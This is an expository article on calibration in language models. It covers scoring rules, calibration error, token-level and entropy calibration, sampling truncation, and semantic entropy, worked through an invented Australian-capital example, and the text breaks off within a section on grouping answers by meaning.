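# Token-level, semantic and verbalized calibration in language models

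## What calibration means and which probabilities a language model offers

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. Forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days they cover. The idea comes from statistics and weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers have since applied it to classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories) and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Calibration matters for a language model because users and other programs may rely on its confidence in answers that nobody has checked.

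A language model offers several such confidences. It computes a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text, and token-level calibration concerns these probabilities. Semantic calibration concerns the total probability of all wordings that share a meaning, which one can work out from the token probabilities. Verbalized calibration concerns the probabilities the model writes in its answers. A model can have one kind of calibration without the others.

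### The weather forecaster

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the definition of calibration that most later work follows. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain close to 30%, and likewise for every other probability they use. A plot of the share of rainy days against the forecast probability then follows the diagonal. Checking this requires only a list of forecasts and a record of the weather, not a "true" probability of rain for any particular day, a notion that Dawid doubted had much practical meaning.

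Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. It is also a fairly weak property. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help residents tell which days will be wet. Forecasters can establish their calibration only by comparing their forecasts with outcomes. Introspection is not enough, because Dawid proved that anyone whose successive forecasts obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, however poor their record so far.

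Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, stated the same condition for classifiers. A classifier outputs a category and a confidence, and it is perfectly calibrated if

P(category is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

### Scores that favour the true probability

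A constant forecast can pass the calibration test, so forecasters also need a measure that favors informative forecasts. A scoring rule assigns a number to a reported probability based on what happened. Studies of language models often use two such rules, the Brier score and log loss. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − y)². Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. A 70% forecast of rain has a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Its log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome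 approaches zero.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the property that makes both scores useful. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score one line of algebra is enough. If the event happens with probability q, the expected score for reporting p is

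q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest report costs 0.21 on average and an exaggerated report of 0.9 costs 0.25. For log loss, the expected cost −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) has zero slope only at p = q, so the honest report is again the unique best one.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what occurred. When q = 0.7, an honest forecaster scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, and one who always reports certainty scores 0.70, so the linear score rewards overstatement. The paper also describes a zero-one score, which is 1 if the forecaster's most probable outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because when rain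 is the likelier outcome, reports of 51% and 99% get the same score. Ordinary accuracy is a score of this kind, so it doesn't measure whether a confidence of 99% was justified.

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probabilities, but training a network on one does not guarantee that it will learn them. Guo and colleagues examined image classifiers trained on log loss and found that a 110-layer network was, on average, far more confident than it was accurate, while an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the network's error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting log loss, meaning that it fitted its probabilities too closely to the training images and they became worse on new ones.

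### Calibration error and ranking

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Within each bin one takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

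AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so an uninformative confidence score gets an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration.

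A hypothetical example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A model answers ten questions, five of them correctly, and three methods each assign a confidence to every answer.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–4 (right) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answer 5 (right) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Answer 6 (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Answers 7–10 (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
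| ECE (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Method A ranks perfectly, since every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, yet it assigns 0.85 to five answers that are all wrong. Method B assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the overall fraction of right answers, so its ECE is zero but it doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) identifies this as a key limitation of ECE. Method C misorders two answers, but four of the five it marks 0.80 are right, as is one of the five it marks 0.20. It is both calibrated and informative, and it has the best Brier score of the three.

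Method A's fault is also easier to repair. Someone with past results could remove the miscalibration by relabelling its 0.95 as 1 and its 0.85 as 0. Relabelling can't help method B, because all ten answers have the same number.

ECE also depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten of method A's answers in a single bin would lower its ECE from 0.45 to 0.40, with no change in the forecasts. This may matter little in practice. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two kinds of confidence across five open models and four sets of questions, and found that switching the ECE estimator changed the gap between them by only 0.005 to 0.027.

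Developers seldom publish any of these figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. The earlier GPT-4 report did. The extra work is unlikely to explain the omission, since the metrics require only a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply both.

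### How a language model produces its probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, a loop known as autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

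P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random from the model's distribution, which can be adjusted with a parameter called temperature. A temperature below 1 concentrates the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. The example below assumes a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

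In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text by minimising log loss. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model responds to a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in series. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a large base model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continuing into loosely related web text.

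Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on examples of instructions and good responses, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates complete responses, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Both methods score the response as a whole, whereas pretraining scores every token.

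### One question, three confidences

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model assigns all of its probability to five answers. The figures are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | Canberra |
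| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | Melbourne |

When the user then asks how confident it is, the model writes that it is "90% sure".

The likeliest string is "Sydney", at 0.35. Each of the five answers opens with a different word, so if every word is one token, 0.35 is also the probability of "Sydney" as the first token, and greedy decoding would give the wrong city. The likeliest meaning, however, is Canberra, because three of the strings express it and their probabilities add up to 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define confidence in a meaning by just this kind of sum. They group the strings into classes and add the probabilities within each class. When the grouping goes by meaning, the probability of the largest class is the semantic confidence, here 0.55. (Semantic entropy measures how widely the probability spreads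 over the same classes.)

The model generates the stated figure of 0.90 as text, in a few more tokens sampled after a further prompt. No step in generation computes it from the 0.35 or the 0.55, so if it agrees with either, training must have produced the agreement.

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Many researchers compensate by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. If each word counts as one token, this raises "It's Canberra" from 0.15 to about 0.39, above "Sydney". But the five adjusted numbers sum to about 1.7, so they no longer form a probability distribution over answers. Kim and Kang point out that ECE nonetheless treats such a number as the probability of being correct.

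Calibration has to be measured over many questions, so this one question can't show whether 0.35, 0.55 or 0.90 is calibrated. Measuring it also requires deciding what counts as the event for each confidence. The 0.35 on "Sydney" as a next token is a forecast about text, so it should be checked against the token that follows in a real document, which may not name the real capital. The 0.55 is a forecast that the most likely meaning matches the reference answer. The model would be semantically calibrated at that level if the most likely meaning were right on 55% of the questions where it had that probability.

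The 0.90 refers to the answer the model gave, so it is checked against whether that answer was correct. Sampling would produce a correct answer to this question 55% of the time, and greedy decoding would never produce one. Kim and Kang therefore require that the confidence and the correctness label in any comparison refer to the same answer. Each kind of calibration is defined by which probability one reads and which outcome one checks it against.

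## Calibration over next tokens and what log loss scores

Base models are pretrained to minimise log loss on text, which directly scores only the probability the model assigns to each next token, not the meaning or truth of an answer. Training on this loss gives good reason to expect token-level calibration on text that people wrote, but less reason to expect it on text that the model generates itself.

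### The loss of a text, token by token

Because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, its log loss is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. If M is the model's distribution and x₁, …, x_T are the tokens, then

−log M(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ −log M(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their log losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41 before rounding. This total is minus the natural logarithm of 0.09, the probability the model gives the whole text.

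Each term in the log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on how it spread the rest. This property is called locality, and Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that log loss is essentially the only strictly proper scoring rule that has it. Locality means that the loss does not account for paraphrases. If a document continues with "Canberra", the loss is the same whether the model put its remaining probability on "It's Canberra" or on "Sydney". Base models are often fairly well calibrated over meanings too, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, but log loss does not score that directly.

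To see what training rewards on average, let D be the text distribution, so that D(x) is the probability of drawing the text x. For any text,

−log M(x) = −log D(x) + log [D(x) / M(x)].

Averaging both sides over texts from D gives

expected log loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M).

H(D) is the entropy of the text distribution, the average of −log D(x). It measures how unpredictable human text would be even to someone who knew D exactly, and training cannot change it. KL(D ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from D to M, is the average of log [D(x) / M(x)]. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing M closer to D.

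The divergence splits by token as well:

KL(D ‖ M) = Σₜ (average over contexts from D) KL(D(next token | context) ‖ M(next token | context)).

Each term is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which tokens follow that context in human text. Suppose, again with invented figures, that texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98, although it puts more probability on the right city. Log loss calibrates probabilities for the event "this token comes next", which Aboulalaâ distinguishes from "this assertion is true".

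A low token probability doesn't mean a continuation is doubtful. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small open model completing a sentence about what a computer is not. "Airplane" makes the sentence true, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.0055 because it divides the probability among roughly 50 plausible continuations.

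No finite corpus provides a next-token frequency for every context, since most long passages occur only once. The network therefore represents similar contexts in similar ways and learns how often a token follows a group of contexts that it treats alike. These group frequencies are enough for calibration. Even a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the corpus would be perfectly calibrated, like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days, but its log loss would be very high.

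### What a miscalibrated model could gain by rescaling

No real model reaches the point where M equals D, so the decomposition alone doesn't show that trained models will be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of a more local argument for yes-or-no outcomes. Under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. If events to which it assigns 0.8 happen only 70% of the time, replacing every 0.8 with 0.7 lowers the loss, because 0.7 is the best single report for those cases. If they happen 80% of the time, no replacement helps. A perfectly calibrated predictor may still be far from the lowest possible loss.

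Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar calculation for the probabilities of whole texts. Let A be the group of texts to which the model assigns more than some threshold probability. M(A) is the chance that the model generates a text in the group, and D(A) is the chance that a text from the training distribution belongs to it. Their measure of miscalibration is the gap

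δ = |M(A) − D(A)|.

Now multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, and divide all probabilities by s·M(A) + 1 − M(A) so that they still sum to 1. The multiplication lowers the log loss of texts in A by log s, and the division raises the log loss of every text by the logarithm of the divisor. If L(1) is the original expected loss, the new one is

L(s) = L(1) − D(A) log s + log(s·M(A) + 1 − M(A)).

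Differentiating with respect to s gives

dL/ds = −D(A)/s + M(A) / (s·M(A) + 1 − M(A)),

which equals M(A) − D(A) at s = 1, where the model is unchanged. The size of the slope is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, some small rescaling lowers the loss.

For example, suppose the group makes up 50% of what the model generates but only 40% of the training distribution. The slope is 0.1, so reducing s lowers the expected loss. The best choice is s = 2/3, which brings the group's share of the model's output down to 40% and lowers the expected loss by about 0.02 per text.

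A small δ is a weak form of calibration because δ compares two totals at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that a model with no knowledge of language can achieve δ = 0 by giving every text the same probability. No text then qualifies for the group under their threshold, so both totals are zero. ECE, by contrast, covers every level of confidence. But the algebra holds for any group, including all next tokens that receive a probability near 0.8. A network that could rescale each such group separately could therefore lower its loss wherever its token probabilities were miscalibrated.

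Whether a model can make these corrections depends on which functions it can represent. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve, sometimes cannot make them. In their example, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half in the overlap and 1 above it. No logistic curve can follow those steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated. A deep network is more flexible because a few extra layers can represent a simple relabelling of its outputs. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect well-trained networks to have made such easy gains already, though this is a heuristic about training and not a theorem.

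The argument also concerns loss on new data, which can differ from training loss, as it did for Guo and colleagues' overconfident image classifiers. Language models usually train on far more data, often using each piece of text only once, so Błasiok and colleagues treat training loss as a close estimate of loss on new text.

### Multiple-choice questions, where one token is the answer

An ordinary answer can be phrased in several ways, and the model's probability is split among them. Lettered multiple-choice questions avoid this split because the prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and so on, and ends with "Answer:", so the model only has to supply a letter. The probability of that letter is then also the probability of the answer it stands for. In a quiz with a reliable answer key, the next letter is nearly always that of the correct option, so a model calibrated over next tokens in such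 documents is also calibrated about correctness.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collaborative test collection, and from four other benchmarks, including LogiQA, a set of logic problems, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

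When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated on most of this material, including the logic problems, which were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples instead of none. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so the good calibration was not simply due to easy questions.

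Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. It was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities if the model could not see the options at all, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of a single answer.

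Replacing the last option with "none of the above" did more damage. The new option was the right answer wherever the one it replaced had been right. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. One possible cause is that "none of the above" is right less often in the quizzes people write than in the altered test. If so, solved examples should have helped, but 20 of them did not. The researchers were concerned that ordinary multiple choice only requires comparing the options, whereas "none of the above" requires judging whether each option is correct by itself.

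They obtained better results by showing one proposed answer at a time and offering "True" and "False" as the lettered options. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. (The same format is the basis of P(True), a method in which a model assesses its own answers.)

These models are now old and small, but a chart reprinted by Kalai and colleagues shows that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. The results support the claim that models are calibrated over a short list of visible answers. They provide little evidence about longer text, where the model has to make hundreds of predictions in a row.

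### How small errors accumulate in generated text

The contexts in the loss decomposition come from D, so pretraining scores the model's predictions only after human-written text, never after its own output. During generation, each sampled token joins the context for the next prediction. If the model samples an odd token, the context becomes unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse and further odd tokens more likely.

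Implausible tokens are hard to avoid in a long text. Aboulalaâ considers a model that gives them a combined probability of 3% at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of sampling none of them is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a million.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured the effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If M equalled D, the model's perplexity would be the same on human text as on text it generated itself. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own. Three other models, of different designs, showed smaller increases.

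They also proved that a low log loss does not rule this out. Their worst-case bound on the gap between the two uncertainties per token grows roughly as √(εT), where ε is the divergence per token and T is the number of tokens in the text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, even a very small divergence of 0.001 per token makes the bound too loose to exclude anything.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied the problem in newer models. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its generations equals its log loss on human text:

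average of −log M(x) over texts from M = average of −log M(x) over texts from D.

Entropy calibration is derived from ordinary calibration. When a classifier gives its top answer a confidence of 0.8, labels sampled from its own distribution would match that answer 80% of the time. Ordinary calibration requires real labels to match it equally often. Entropy calibration also compares sampled and real outcomes, but it scores them by log loss rather than as right or wrong, and it takes one average over all cases. Text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

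The experiments covered four families of open models, from about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each of three sources: Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. It received 128 tokens of each passage and generated up to about 1,000 more. As the text went on, log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly on the human-written continuations, while entropy per token kept rising on the models' own.

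Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which calibration error is proportional to model size raised to some exponent, so an exponent of zero would mean that size makes no difference. The fitted exponent was around −0.05 for the articles and stories and around −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model 140 times larger would have about a fifth less error on prose and about three-quarters less on code. The two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved somewhat faster with size than the two older ones.

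Their explanation is that language contains many rare items. In a simplified model of generation, the text derails whenever it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of derailing at each step shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. For the programming solutions, α is about 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33. The predictions are near the measured values, but the authors acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

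These measurements also limit the rescaling argument. Kalai and colleagues' δ compares how often human and generated texts exceed a given probability, and entropy calibration compares the average log probabilities of the same texts. If the averages differ, δ must be above zero for at least some thresholds. Such a difference probably arises because rescaling whole texts is much harder than rescaling next tokens. To rescale whole texts, a model that generates one token at a time would have to work out at every step how probable the finished text would be.

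### The price of truncation

In practice, developers suppress unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less probable without removing any. All three methods make long generations more coherent, but they also move the next-token distribution away from the one fitted in training. Top-k and top-p sampling give some tokens a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite if one of those tokens occurs in a human-written text.

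Cao and colleagues measured this cost for temperatures between 0.8 and 1, using log loss on human text as a measure of lost diversity. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss. The temperature that brought the entropy calibration error to zero was similar for small and large models, as expected if size hardly affects the error. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches models to follow requests, also reduced entropy and raised log loss, and in some of the largest models it left entropy too low. Current chatbots can therefore be fluent over long answers even if their base models have poor entropy calibration.

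In theory, the trade-off is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that applying a temperature to the probabilities of entire texts, instead of single tokens, can restore entropy calibration without raising log loss. As with δ, the slope is zero at the temperature with the lowest log loss, and a zero slope means that the two averages agree. But computing the adjusted probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues replace that sum with predictions of future entropy, which is how uncertain the rest of the text will be if the model picks a given token. They prove that the method works if another model can learn to make these predictions accurately, but they describe their own procedure as impractical.

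*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) offers a more practical version, called EPIC. It estimates entropy over a limited number of future steps and adjusts each token's probability accordingly. To save computation, it makes the estimate for only a few candidate tokens. With the best setting of its single parameter, the adjustment matches the average future entropy to that of human text and cannot raise log loss. In the paper's tests on creative writing, summarisation and mathematics problems, EPIC did better than top-k and top-p sampling.

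## Calibration over the meanings of answers and how it is measured

A language model doesn't output its semantic confidence, so researchers estimate it by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the largest group's share of the samples. But much of the early work on this method tested only whether it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

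### From sampled answers to semantic confidence

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sample several answers, often ten, and group two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be too. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

The entailment test takes the question into account. "Canberra" by itself asserts nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" it entails "The capital is Canberra". Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. DeBERTa is much smaller than most of the language models they tested. They also labelled 300 answers by hand and found that DeBERTa's labels were correct 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time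 on questions about a passage.

In symbols, for a question x and a semantic class c,

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over all strings s in c,

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over all classes c.

In the Australian example, the entropy over the five strings is 1.47 nats, the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Merging the three ways of saying Canberra leaves three meanings, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and lowers the entropy to 0.93 nats. The difference is uncertainty about how to phrase "Canberra", which doesn't matter to the user.

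A real model spreads its probability over too many strings to list, so researchers work from samples. Suppose ten samples contain "Sydney" four times, "Canberra" three times and each of the other three strings once. The count-based estimator uses the share of samples in each group, which gives Canberra 5/10, or 0.50. The probability-weighted estimator adds the model's probabilities for the sampled strings in each group and divides by the total for all groups. If each distinct string counts once, this gives exactly 0.55, because all five strings have appeared. Adding a string's probability every time it recurs would weight common strings by both frequency and probability, and would put Sydney ahead at 0.53. The count-based estimator needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities.

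Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also adjust for length by taking geometric means of token probabilities, then rescale the group totals to sum to 1. They acknowledge that the adjustment has little theoretical justification. In the Australian example, it raises Canberra's share from 0.55 to 0.74. This may do little harm if the aim is only to rank answers, but the share is no longer the probability that the model will answer Canberra.

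### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model had to answer trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it answered conversational questions about a passage. With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples fell into 3.9 groups on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right. Simply counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

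Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test aimed at what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For instance, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant in one sample and a different variant in the next. The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, search queries, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems, for a total of 30 combinations. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld source passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 to compute entropy and one at 0.1 to judge for correctness. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

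| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

This version of P(True) gives the model its own sampled answers and has it judge whether the most likely one is true. The count-based form of semantic entropy did about as well as the probability-weighted form.

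Longer texts contain many claims, so two samples may agree on some and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's uncertainty score was the average semantic entropy over these questions. This score separated true from false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

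AUROC measures only ranking, so none of these results shows that the models were semantically calibrated. Entropy is also not a probability of being right. A model that gave one meaning a probability of 0.74 and four others 0.065 each would have the same entropy as in the Australian example, 0.93 nats, but a much higher semantic confidence.

Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over the Brier score, arguing that a Brier score would require the total probability of every way to phrase the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text. Counting samples largely removes this obstacle, because the share of samples that express a given meaning is an unbiased estimate of its probability. The estimate is noisy with ten samples, but one can check it against accuracy over thousands of questions.

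### Measuring and tuning semantic calibration

In a workshop paper, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) asked whether adjusting the temperature could improve calibration. In a fuller study, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), they tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from memory, but for SQuAD they received a passage containing the answer.

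Earlier researchers usually sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 1, but Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model and question set. The table shows the calibration error of count-based semantic confidence, measured with a variant of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of answers.

| Questions | Model | Worse of the two usual temperatures | Better of the two | Fitted temperature (value) |
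|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (1.26) |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (1.80) |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (1.18) |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (2.00) |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (2.41) |
| Natural Questions | Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (1.70) |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (1.38) |
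| SQuAD | Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (1.75) |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.104 (1.09) |

When the models answered from memory, they were badly overconfident at the worse of the usual temperatures, and fitting the temperature improved calibration in five of six cases. It never improved calibration on SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of questions correctly and their high confidence was already justified. It did improve ranking there, raising the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen to 0.78, from 0.67 at the better of the usual temperatures. Every fitted temperature in the table is above 1, which suggests that these models' token distributions were too concentrated.

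Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature at the token level, adjusting it to lower either the log loss on reference answers or a variant that spreads the probability out wherever the model's top token is wrong. They used the Brier score of semantic confidence only to choose among the resulting settings. They also tried more flexible corrections, which did worse. One learned a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary, and another used a small network to predict a temperature at each position. With Llama on Natural Questions, these left errors of 0.168 and 0.149, compared with 0.057 for a single temperature. They suggest that a flexible method can lower its loss by fitting filler words, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

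Some of their choices affect how well their results generalize. They fitted a separate temperature for each question set, using about 60,000 questions with reference answers each time, though a single parameter probably needs far fewer. Their scoring was also lenient, because they drew up to four answers from the largest group and counted the group as right if any of them matched the reference. A group that wrongly mixes right and wrong answers can therefore still count as right.

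However, when the final answer comes from the largest group, as in Lamb and colleagues' rule, the confidence and the correctness label refer to the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues instead judged a separate low-temperature answer, which may differ from the meaning that most samples express, as "Sydney" does in the Australian example. Because of this difference, semantic entropy generally ranked answers better under Lamb and colleagues' rule.

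Temperature affects meanings less predictably than it affects strings. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares its token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. In the Australian example, this leaves Canberra and Sydney tied at 0.48. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution over strings and raises Canberra's share from 0.55 to 0.58, because a meaning with several wordings gains from the flattening. Raising the temperature can therefore increase semantic confidence. This effect was probably small in Lamb and colleagues' tests, whose prompts encouraged brief answers with few possible wordings.

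The best temperature also depends on the purpose. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at 0.5, which balanced accurate samples against varied ones that reveal more of the possible meanings, but Farquhar and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the details of sampling. Neither finding identifies the temperature at which semantic confidence matches accuracy. Finding that temperature requires questions with known answers.

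### Deciding which answers mean the same thing

These numbers depend on the grouping. If the entailment model put each of the three ways of saying Canberra in its own group, Sydney would be the largest group, with a share of 0.35. The procedure would then report the wrong answer, with lower confidence.

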